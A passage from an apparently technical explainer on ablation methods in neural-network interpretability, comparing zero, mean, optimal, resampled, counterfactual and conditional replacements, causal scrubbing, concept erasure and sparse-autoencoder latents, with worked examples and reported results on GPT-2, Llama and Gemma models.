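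The constant that a search finds can depend on where it starts. The value 8 − √5, about 5.76, also gives an output of 5 and an error of 16, so both constants are optimal by the definition. A search that starts at zero and takes small steps would end at this lower value, which is far below anything the component produces.

Asiaee gives a formula for an approximate optimum that avoids the search. For each input it uses the slope g and the curvature h of the loss at the component's natural activation:

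c* = (sum of h·a − sum of g) / (sum of h)

If the slopes are zero and the curvature is the same everywhere, this is the mean. Otherwise, inputs on which the loss is more sensitive get more weight. The formula assumes the replacement stays close to the original activation, and it can mislead when the replacement is far away. In the (a − 8)² example, the slopes are zero and the curvatures are 8 and 72, so the formula gives 10.8. The error at 10.8 is about 24, which is worse than the error at the mean.

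Something similar may have happened in one of Asiaee's experiments, which replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the hidden units in the last block of an image classifier. With constants from the formula, accuracy before any retraining fell from 84.6% to between 71.6% and 76.1%, while a variant that used plain means stayed at 83.2% or higher. The two variants didn't replace the same units, so the constants may not explain the whole gap. Asiaee points to another cause in related tests, which is that the best constant for replacing one unit may be a poor choice when many are replaced. Refitting the constants together reduced the problem.

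### Results in GPT-2-small

Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 components of GPT-2-small (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers), using a task in which the model completes sentences with the right name. They measured the effect of each ablation as a KL divergence.

| Method | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this effect, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
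|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, using the optimal constant removes two thirds of the mean-ablation effect and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect. The averages differ even more, probably because the other methods do great damage on a few components. The average effect of optimal ablation is less than a tenth of the average effect of mean ablation.

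Two methods have a rank correlation of 1 when they put the components in the same order of importance. The ranking from optimal ablation agrees best with the one from counterfactual ablation, which the researchers regard as the best of the earlier measures of lost information. But counterfactual ablation is not ground truth, so this agreement can't establish that either ranking is right.

Averaging over counterfactual prompts made little difference here, although Wang and colleagues had a good reason to do it. It may matter more when researchers remove many components at once, as they do when testing whether a small part of the model can perform the task alone.

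The zero-ablation figures are probably too low, because Li and Janson left every component unchanged at the first position, a padding token that is the same in every prompt. Activations there are pure offset, so the mean and the optimum would have preserved them. Zero ablation would have removed them, and in many models the offsets whose removal does the most damage occur at that position.

A circuit is a small set of connections that can perform a task while the researcher ablates all the others. Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2-small has 32,491 connections. Fitting constants for each of thousands of possible circuits would take too long, so they used gradient descent to search for the circuit and the constants together. When they kept about 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean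 ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

Li and Janson also evaluated circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for the name task and for a task of completing a date range with a later year. When everything outside the circuit was ablated with optimal constants, an automated search found circuits of the same size with losses 29% and 42% lower than those of the manual circuits. With the older methods, even circuits smaller than the manual ones beat them by 70–85%. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods made good circuits look bad by feeding them misleading values. This is plausible if the manual circuits contain the important parts, but they may lack some of them.

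Causal tracing is used to study where a model stores facts. Researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore some components' original activations and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The usual corruption is random noise, but Li and Janson used a fitted constant instead, in the larger model GPT-2-XL. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. In groups centred on layers 15–23, where little seems to happen, recovery averaged 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise.

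The results with constants also cast doubt on an earlier claim that the last token of the subject is a special site for recalling facts. Restoring groups of five feed-forward layers at that token alone recovered 19.3% with noise and 11.1% with constants. Restoring them at all the subject's tokens recovered 33.8% with noise and 35.2% with constants. However, the researchers fitted each constant to make the model perform well with the tested components restored, which could exaggerate the peaks.

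In another application, they read off GPT-2-XL's prediction from an intermediate layer by replacing the output of every later attention layer at the last token with a constant. The result was closer to the model's final prediction than that of the tuned lens, which uses a learned linear map for the same purpose.

### Is the excess all spoofing?

Li and Janson argue that any damage an ablation does beyond the optimal effect comes entirely from spoofing. Every total ablation removes all the component's information about the input, so lost information can't explain why one does more damage than another.

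This is correct given their definitions, but "spoofing" then has to cover everything that isn't lost information, including the loss of a needed offset. In the A + B example, zeroing A caused an error of 100 and the optimal effect is 0, so the whole 100 counts as spoofing. A carried no information about the input, though, and the error is more naturally described as a missing term in the sum. Part of the excess under zero ablation in GPT-2-small could also come from missing offsets. Mean ablation keeps the offset, so its excess is better evidence that false or confusing values do damage.

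The size of the excess also depends on how we measure loss. With squared error, the excess in the (a − 8)² example is 1 for the mean and 16 for a resample. With average absolute error, the mean, the resample and the constant 10.24 all give a loss of 4, so neither the mean nor the resample has any excess, while zero gives a loss of 59. The network and the inserted values are the same in both cases, so we can't treat the excess as a fixed quantity of false information that the replacement adds.

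The optimal effect is not a clean measure of lost information either, because it can be too high. Suppose the network output 1 whenever a was below 10 and 9 otherwise. No constant could make it output 5, and every constant would give an average squared error of 32. Guessing 5 would give an error of 16, so half of the optimal effect would come from the network's inability to express uncertainty. Li and Janson acknowledge that some components may have no value that hedges between inputs.

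It can also be too low. A fitted constant might push the rest of the network into solving the task in a way it normally doesn't. The researchers mention this risk but think it unlikely that a model would keep many dormant mechanisms for a complex task. To check, they fitted constants for random circuits of 400–500 connections on the name task:

| Ablation of everything else | Loss of random circuits | Loss of the circuit found by search |
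|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

Fitted constants cut the random circuits' loss by 40% compared with means, but their loss was still about 15 times that of the circuit found by search. So the constants can't perform the task by themselves. They might still give a well-chosen circuit help that it wouldn't get in the intact model, and this check can't measure how much.

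### Limits of the fitted constant

The best constant depends on the task. If a in the example were 9 on 90% of inputs instead of half, the best output would be 1.8 and the best constant would fall from 10.24 to about 9.34. More importantly, the constant can contain everything the task's inputs have in common. A component that only signals "a name is repeated in this text" would have zero effect under optimal ablation on a task where every prompt repeats a name. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem for the mean by averaging over a different set of prompts, but optimal ablation as defined fits its constant on the task's own inputs.

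Like mean ablation, optimal ablation hides offsets. If optimally ablating an always-active component has little effect, the model can do the task with the component fixed at some constant value, but that value may need to be nonzero.

Training the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, could make zero a neutral value, because later layers would learn that a zero may mean "missing". Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then measure lost information more accurately. But retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and dropout tends to make many components redundant with one another, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does.

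Optimal ablation showed little advantage over the mean in its main independent test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different baselines. It scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour departed from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is perfect. On the name task in GPT-2-small, the scores were 0.29 with means, 0.30 with optimal constants and 0.03 with counterfactual values. On multiple-choice questions in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, they were 0.21, 0.11 and 0.07 respectively.

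Mueller and colleagues point out that this comparison favours counterfactual ablation, because they used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits too. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the selected connections directly. The order reversed for that model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. These differences are small and come from a single model.

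The benchmark also didn't test the full version of optimal ablation. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants separately rather than together with the circuit, then used a linear approximation to estimate each connection's effect. They found the full method too slow for larger models. This may be why optimal ablation has been slow to spread. Park and colleagues left it for future work, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it only as an option.

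Mueller and colleagues also report a more basic objection from several earlier studies, that a component may never produce the inserted constant on any real input, whether or not the constant was fitted. Researchers who raised this objection prefer to insert only activations that the component actually produces.

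## Replacing the activation with a sampled value

An always-active component usually varies from input to input, and replacing its activation with a constant removes that variation, even if the constant is a value the component often produces. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tests one such constant with "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common activation. If a researcher instead draws a new replacement value each time from the component's usual distribution, the component keeps its usual level and spread and loses only its connection with the current input.

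### Where the replacement comes from

These methods work like any other ablation, except that the researcher averages the effects over many draws as well as many inputs. Only the chosen component receives a drawn value, and the other components at its layer keep their values from the input x.

The methods differ in the source of the draw, and so in how much the replacement still has in common with x.

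| Method | What the researcher draws | What the replacement keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Resample from any input | The component's activation on a random input from a stated set | Whatever is constant across the set |
| Resample from similar inputs | Its activation on a random input that shares a stated property with x | That property as well |
| Counterfactual pair | Its activation on an altered copy of x | Everything except the altered detail |
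| Matched Gaussian | A number from a normal distribution with the component's mean and variance | Only the mean and variance |
| Conditional draw | A value that is plausible given the other activations | Whatever the other activations reveal |
| Projection onto a learned model | A natural-looking version of an activation the researcher has already edited | Whatever survives the edit and the added noise |

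The term "resample ablation" is used for different methods. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* use it for inserting an activation from an altered version of the input. This is counterfactual ablation, which keeps much more of the original input than a random draw does.

Even "any input" involves a choice. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* drew its replacements from random characters, from random tokens, and from text written by the language model OPT. Suppose a component has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the inputs under study, but μ′ and σ′ on the source inputs. If a later layer multiplies the activation by w, the average squared error is

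w²·[(μ − μ′)² + σ² + σ′²]

With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on both sets, the error is 8w². If random characters raise the component's mean to 13, the error is 17w², and more than half of it comes from the change in the mean. Resampling therefore preserves an offset only if the source inputs have the same offset.

### What survives the draw

When they do, the error is again 2w²σ². A matched Gaussian gives the same error because its draws have the same mean and variance as resampled values and are also independent of the current input.

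The offset drops out in both cases, which is why sampling suits always-active components. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, these formulas put the squared error of zeroing at about 165 times that of resampling. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, calls resampling "probably the most principled" method, partly because every inserted value occurs naturally and so is more likely to preserve features such as extreme outliers.

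The sampled value also has to come from the right position in the text, because massive activations occur only at certain tokens. Li and Janson copied activations position by position. If the source prompt was longer than the original, they used only its beginning, and if it was shorter, they padded the start.

Resampling, like mean replacement, preserves any information that is constant across the inputs. Miller and colleagues found a clear example in tiny transformers whose weights had been compiled from known programs. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit as the connections a model needs when all the others are set to zero, but had searched for it with resampled values. Some of the information the programs use is the same in every input, and zeroing destroys it, so the circuit defined by zeroing contained more connections than one defined by resampling. When Miller and colleagues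 used resampling in the definition too, and had every search method ablate connections rather than whole components, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

Resampled values and draws from a matched Gaussian can still have different effects if the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a component is 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half. A later unit that fires only when the component is between 9.5 and 10.5 never fires on resampled values, but it fires on about 38% of Gaussian draws. The Gaussian fits even worse when the component is usually zero. If a component is 5 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, about 46% of Gaussian draws are negative, and practically none are near 5.

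They can also differ if the component has several entries that vary together. Suppose two entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, always change together by the same amount, and a later unit adds them. Resampling both from the same input gives an average squared error of 8 in the sum. Drawing each from its own Gaussian gives 6, because separate draws partly cancel.

### Resampling from inputs that share a property

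The main argument for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* examines what researchers mean when they say that part of a network "doesn't matter". If the network never used the activation at all, replacing it with an enormous number would have no effect. Doing so would break most real networks, so researchers rarely mean that the activation is unused.

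A more useful claim is that the network may need the activations to be typical but doesn't use the information they carry about the particular input. Replacing the activation with one from another, randomly chosen input tests this claim.

Causal scrubbing extends the test from single components to whole explanations. Suppose a network takes three numbers and computes whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant.

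The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, A's activations on these inputs should be interchangeable. B's should not be, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part, it picks a random source input from those the explanation treats as equivalent, and it swaps in the activations from all these inputs in the same run. It then averages the loss over many runs. If the explanation is correct, the loss should be almost unchanged.

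Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%. An explanation that combined them scored 72%, because it was more specific and so permitted more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs used in a single run. In a two-layer language model, a first explanation of how the model continues repeated sequences scored 35%, and a revised one scored 86%. It is unclear how good these scores are, and one of the researchers later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

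In the linear case, we can calculate what a shared property preserves. If the property accounts for a share s of the activation's variance, the average squared error is

2w²σ²·(1 − s)

For example, a component might average 12 on plural nouns and 8 on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the groups are equally common, the total variance is 5, and grammatical number accounts for 80% of it. Resampling from all nouns gives an error of 10w², while resampling only from nouns of the same grammatical number gives 2w², because it measures only the variation that grammatical number doesn't explain.

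When the sampled input must share a very specific property with the original, there are few inputs to draw from. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with particular names at six particular positions. The web probably contains only one such text. If so, the original input is the only possible source, and the test gives no information because the swap leaves the activation unchanged.

Causal scrubbing also cannot show which of two properties the component detects if they always occur together in the data, because both properties permit the same swaps.

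### Counterfactual pairs

The two prompts in a counterfactual pair are almost identical; in the name task, for example, only the names differ. If the activations on the two prompts have the same mean and variance and a correlation of ρ, the linear error is 2w²σ²·(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, this is a tenth of the error from an independent resample.

A small effect therefore shows that the component responds little to the altered detail, or that later layers make little use of its response. The component could still carry much other information about the sentence. This precision is useful, but Li and Janson point out that someone has to devise suitable pairs for each task, which may be impossible for some tasks, especially more general behaviours.

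### Noise and false answers

Resampled results are noisy. In the (a − 8)² example, the average squared error of a resample is 32, and an estimate of that average from 100 independent draws still has a standard error of 3.2. *The Hydra Effect* advises averaging over several samples to get meaningful results.

An average can also hide failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resampling to look for the inputs on which three published circuits behave least like the full model. Two of the circuits failed to match the model even on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

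A bigger problem is that a resampled activation can carry the source input's answer. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the blog post about their paper, reports that mean ablation gives 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gives 0%, because it pushes the model towards a different sport.

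If the source prompts were drawn independently and the sports were equally common, the source prompt would have the right sport about a third of the time. An accuracy of zero suggests that the source prompts always had a different answer. If so, the experiment inserted a wrong answer every time, and the fall from 33% to 0% measures the effect of inserting that answer rather than any further loss of information.

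A sampled value that favors the wrong answer can also make a component look indispensable when the network could do without it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a score is positive, and the score is the sum of two components minus 1. Both components are 2 on one input, giving a score of 3, and both are −2 on another. Replacing one component's value on the first input with its value from the second gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which changes the answer to "no". Setting that component to zero instead gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer stays "yes".

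*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen with every component at once. In its idealised model, replacing any one of the relevant components with its value from a matched input flips the decision, but removing any one of them from the weights does not. No other component takes over from the removed one in this model, although researchers often conclude that one has when they see this pattern.

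Sampling has an advantage, however, if a network does have backups. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network, trained with dropout, that relies on module M2 and switches to module M3 when M2 is missing. Setting M2 to zero or to its mean triggers the switch, so M2 appears unimportant. A resampled value looks like normal activity, so the network keeps relying on M2 and performs badly. The drop in performance reveals M2's normal role, but its size also depends on how misleading the inserted value is.

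### Is mean ablation a cheap form of resampling?

A reader of Miller and colleagues' blog post asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less computation. One of the researchers replied that resampling takes no more computation, because both methods just insert a different value. They added that the mean can still be preferable, because a resampled value biases the model towards one particular wrong output.

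The reader had in mind a version of resampling that takes more compute because it averages the network's output over all possible replacements. Let f be the output, x the activations left alone, and y those replaced. The target is the average of f(x, y) over all values of y. On this view, mean ablation and a single resample both approximate that average with less compute. Mean ablation uses f(x, average y), and a single resample uses f(x, y) for one value of y.

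In the (a − 8)² example, that quantity is 5. Mean ablation always gives 4, which is slightly too low, while a resample gives either 1 or 9, which is correct only on average.

If we average the outputs of many resamples and then calculate the error, we get 16, the same as with the best constant. If we calculate the error for each resample and then average, we get 32. Most ablation studies do the latter, so their resampling results include the harm done by each false value. The reader is right that the mean and the resample can approximate the same average output, but the researcher's objection applies whenever a study calculates the error for each resample separately.

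Replacing the activation with its average over n random inputs falls between resampling and mean ablation. The linear error is w²σ²·(1 + 1/n). This equals the resampling error of 2w²σ² for one input, drops to 1.25w²σ² for four, and approaches the mean-ablation error of w²σ² as n grows.

Miller and colleagues saw a similar trend in a real circuit, the one for the name task in GPT-2. The original study reported that this circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. In the blog post's experiments, this score rose with the number of prompts in the average, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published figure. They suggest that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many only removes information.

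### Two units that always agree

A resampled value can be natural for a component and still be impossible in combination with the values in the rest of the network. Suppose two units, u and v, are always equal, and each is 9 half the time and 11 the other half. A later unit computes (u − v)², so its natural output is always 0. A researcher replaces u and leaves v unchanged.

| Replacement for u | Possible outputs | Average output |
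|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81 or 121 | 101 |
| Mean, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample, 9 or 11 | 0 or 4 | 2 |
| Matched Gaussian | Any value from 0 upwards | 2 |
| Draw conditioned on v | 0 | 0 |

Resampling u matches its own distribution, but half the time it pairs a 9 with an 11, which never happens naturally. Replacing u with its mean, 10, does less damage, even though u never takes that value.

The resample and the Gaussian have the same average output because the average of a squared difference depends only on means, variances and correlations. If we square the output to measure the error, the average is 8 for the resample and 10 for the Gaussian.

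If the researcher replaces both units with their values from the same other input, the output is 0 again. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* discusses whether to draw values jointly or separately for components labeled irrelevant in an explanation, and treats the two options as tests of slightly different hypotheses. By default, the method draws all the irrelevant inputs to a given part together, to keep some of their usual correlations.

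Separate draws can also reduce variation. If the later unit computed u + v instead, its variance would fall from 4 to 2. Redwood Research warns that if such variation is harmful noise, removing it improves performance and makes an incomplete explanation look more accurate.

### Conditioning on the other activations

Drawing u from values possible given v avoids impossible pairs. Researchers who study how much a model's inputs matter have used this approach for years. Li and Janson describe one method that replaces a pixel with a value drawn to suit the surrounding patch, and another that uses a generative model to fill in the missing part of an image.

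They doubt that the idea carries over to the inside of a network. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly every replacement produces a combination of values that natural inputs don't. They think such a combination is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to the original. Even a combination that does occur naturally can make those layers respond as if a different input were present.

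The near-exact recovery also means a conditional draw may change very little. If the other activations account for 99% of a component's variance, the linear error is 0.02w²σ², a hundredth of the error from an ordinary resample.

Conditional replacement can hide an important component. Suppose the network's output is u, and the network doesn't use v. Resampling u without conditioning on v gives an average squared error of 2. Because v determines u, a draw conditioned on v always restores u's original value, so the error is 0 even though the output depends entirely on u. A small effect under conditional replacement shows only that the component adds little information beyond what the other activations contain.

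Language models contain duplicated information. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three main name heads in GPT-2-small, the model's preference for the right name changed by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Here the network itself used the duplicates, whereas in a conditional draw the sampling procedure uses them to choose the replacement value. Ablating the duplicates together avoids both problems.

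### Learned models of natural activations

A conditional draw requires a model of which activations occur together across the thousands of entries in a hidden state. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, using one billion hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model. They used diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic examples.

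To repair an activation after an edit, they first subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They mix the result with an equal weight of random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, which moves the activation towards those the model was trained on. Finally, they restore the original scale and add the means back. Adding more noise lets the model make larger corrections but preserves less of the starting activation.

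The activations that the model generates from pure noise are close to real ones. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for generated activations and 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The distance between two samples of real activations was 2.60.

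They also passed unedited activations through the repair process, which raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder. An ablation that used this process would need the same control, because the repair itself would cause part of the measured effect.

Luo and colleagues used the method for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to push the model's text towards a concept. Strong steering tends to make the text incoherent. In a test with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, repairing the steered activations produced more of the intended concept at the same level of fluency.

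Other methods are designed to keep the edit natural. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model predicting a distribution whose mean moves from 300 to 700. As the mean moves, the model's activations follow a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line gave predictions far from the intended distributions, while moving them along a fitted curve gave much closer ones. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) uses a learned flow to change an activation in small steps, each of which depends on the activation's current value and a description of the desired concept.

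Steering is meant to preserve most of the original activation, whereas ablation is meant to cut its link with the input. In the u = v example, suppose a researcher resamples u and gets the impossible pair (11, 9). This is equally far from the natural pairs (9, 9) and (11, 11), so a good repair could end at either. Moving to (9, 9) undoes the ablation, and moving to (11, 11) changes v as well. The output is 0 in both cases, so the researcher learns nothing about u alone.

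Luo and colleagues' main models are also limited to one layer and treat each token separately. Their training data left out the token that marks the beginning of each text, where language models often have massive activations, so the models have not learned which activations are natural there. Even an activation that looks natural at the edited layer may produce its effect through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, as Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*.

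## Always-active directions and dictionary features

Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers also ablate directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the entries in a hidden state. Its activation on an input is a coordinate that measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction. For many directions, this coordinate never comes near zero. The zero point also depends on the origin from which we measure.

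### Where a direction's zero lies

The usual way to remove a direction is to project it out. If u is the direction, with length 1, and v is the hidden state, the coordinate is u·v. The projection, proj(v), is the vector (u·v)u, and subtracting it gives

v′ = v − proj(v)

This sets the coordinate to 0, so it is zero ablation for a direction. The coordinate is measured from the origin, where every entry of the hidden state is zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that the origin is a poor stand-in for the absence of a concept. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree.

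They measure from a reference point v₀ instead, such as the average activation over examples without the concept. The hidden state is v₀ plus the difference v − v₀, and they remove the direction only from the difference:

v′ = v₀ + (v − v₀) − proj(v − v₀)

Since proj(v − v₀) equals proj(v) − proj(v₀), this simplifies to

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀)

The last term gives every hidden state the coordinate of the reference point.

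Suppose hidden states have two entries and average (7, 1) on examples without the concept and (10, 5) on examples with it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector u in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages have coordinates of 5 and 10 along u. The hidden state (14, 2) has a coordinate of 0.6 × 14 + 0.8 × 2 = 10.

- Measured from the origin, removal gives (14, 2) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, −6), with a coordinate of 0.
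- Measured from the concept-free average, it gives (8, −6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, −2), with a coordinate of 5.

Removal from the origin moves the hidden state by 10, twice the distance between the two averages. It also changes hidden states that never contained the concept. For example, it moves (7, 1) to (4, −3), while the shifted version leaves (7, 1) unchanged.

Both versions delete the same information and differ only in the level they insert. If the coordinate is 5 half the time and 10 the other half, replacing it with 0 gives an average squared error of 62.5, compared with 12.5 for 5 and 6.25 for the mean, 7.5. The mean gives the smallest error, as before, but 5 is the right value for testing what the network would do if the concept were absent.

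Marshall and colleagues found that one recurrent language model produced incoherent text when the direction's component was removed relative to the origin, but coherent text with the shifted version. They attribute the difference to the added term, proj(v₀), which is the same for every input and so restores the component's level without adding information about the input. They tested one model and one concept, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

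### Erasing a concept while keeping the mean

Concept erasure, a related technique with a stricter aim, edits activations so that no linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the entries, can detect a concept in them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For grammatical number, for example, singular and plural nouns must have the same average activation.

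The erasers considered here have the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Adding b moves all the averages by the same amount, so only P affects whether they coincide. This leaves b free to minimize the average squared change to the activations. As with the constant for a single component, the best choice keeps the overall mean where it was.

The resulting eraser is

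r(x) = x − A(x − E[x])

where E[x] is the overall mean and A is a matrix that picks out the part of the variation responsible for the correlation with the concept. This uses the mean over all examples as the reference point, not the mean over concept-free examples. In the two-entry example, it would leave the average coordinate at 7.5 if the groups were equally common. Marshall and colleagues report that preliminary trials of LEACE gave them no better control over their models' behaviour, and often made it worse.

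The matrix A also corrects for correlations between entries. Suppose the first entry is 10 + c + n and the second is n, where c is +1 or −1 depending on the concept and n is unrelated variation. The group averages differ only in the first entry. Projecting out that entry from the origin sets it to 0, and projecting it out from the mean sets it to 10. LEACE computes n from the second entry, so it can subtract c alone and leave 10 + n. All three edits remove the concept, but only LEACE preserves the unrelated variation in the first entry.

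Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, using either LEACE or SAL, an older method that has no constant term and doesn't correct for correlations. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

A predictor that ignored context and used only token frequencies would score 2.90. The SAL-edited model did worse, which missing information can't fully explain. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra damage came from the shifted mean, because SAL also lacks the correction for correlations. LEACE also did worse than token frequencies alone in Pythia-6.9B, where it raised the loss to 3.57, compared with 2.66 for token frequencies.

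An edit at one layer changes the average activation at the next, so a mean from the intact network would be the wrong reference point when erasing at several layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers in order, computing each layer's mean after editing all the earlier layers.

The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a concept seems to matter most. In the language model BERT, an iterative method called INLP removed 360 dimensions and still didn't fully erase part of speech. Its effect on predictions was largest at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and its effect was largest at layer 11. INLP's effect may be due more to removing hundreds of dimensions than to removing part-of-speech information.

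Giving examples with and without a concept the same average score doesn't remove every trace of the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the score can still rank examples correctly after erasure. For example, if the score is always 10 without the concept, and with the concept is 11 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest, both averages are 10. But if we pair an example that has the concept with one that doesn't, the one that has it scores higher 90% of the time. A later layer with a threshold at 10.5 could use this difference.

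### What zero means for a dictionary latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes a hidden state x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction from the learned dictionary, and fᵢ is the activation of the corresponding latent, which is zero or positive in most SAEs. The decoder bias b is the same for every input, and e is the part of the hidden state that the SAE does not reconstruct.

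Setting latent i to zero and leaving everything else unchanged gives

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

This subtracts only the latent's own contribution. The bias, the other latents and the error may also have components along dᵢ, and those remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablates latents this way, leaving the error unchanged. Keeping the error matters because the reconstruction alone makes predictions worse. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that replacing GPT-2's hidden states with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.081, nearly as much as the average effect of ablating one of the 50 most important latents (0.097).

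Zeroing an SAE latent removes the part of an offset that the SAE represents with that latent, but not the part in its bias. For example, a network might have a direction whose coordinate always lies between 100 and 102. One SAE might have a bias of 100 along that direction and a latent that ranges from 0 to 2. Zeroing the latent then leaves the coordinate at 100, a value that occurs naturally. Another SAE for the same network might have no bias along the direction and a latent that ranges from 100 to 102. Zeroing that latent would set the coordinate to 0, far outside its natural range.

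Many SAEs are closer to the first case by design. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) subtracts the mean from activations before passing them to the SAE. Delisle and Tan do the same and add the mean back to the reconstruction, so zeroing every latent would leave the mean plus a learned bias. Zero-ablating a latent in such an SAE is more like mean-ablating a neuron than zero-ablating one.

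However, zeroing a latent can change the offset. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and found a group of frequently active latents whose directions line up with the decoder bias. These latents add to the offset or counteract it. A researcher can check for such latents by comparing the direction dᵢ with the bias b and measuring how often the activation fᵢ is exactly zero.

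*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* describes mean ablation of a latent as adding (m − fᵢ)dᵢ to the hidden state, where m is the latent's average activation. At tokens where the latent doesn't fire, this still adds m·dᵢ.

### Dense latents and opposite pairs

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that such latents were a by-product of training, because an SAE is supposed to learn features that are rarely active.

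To test this, they took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, many dense latents appeared again. They found the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The dense signals therefore come from the model's activations, not from the SAE.

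They zeroed the directions, but the choice of zero should matter little in this test because the edited activations were used only to train another SAE, whose biases can absorb any constant. If the language model had run on those activations, the missing offset could itself have caused damage.

Some of the dense latents track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, some separate nouns and verbs from function words, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

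Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the similarity of two latents' decoder directions by the similarity of their encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a pair with a similarity of −0.95 for both scores 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent. Similar pairs appeared in GPT-2 and in another type of SAE.

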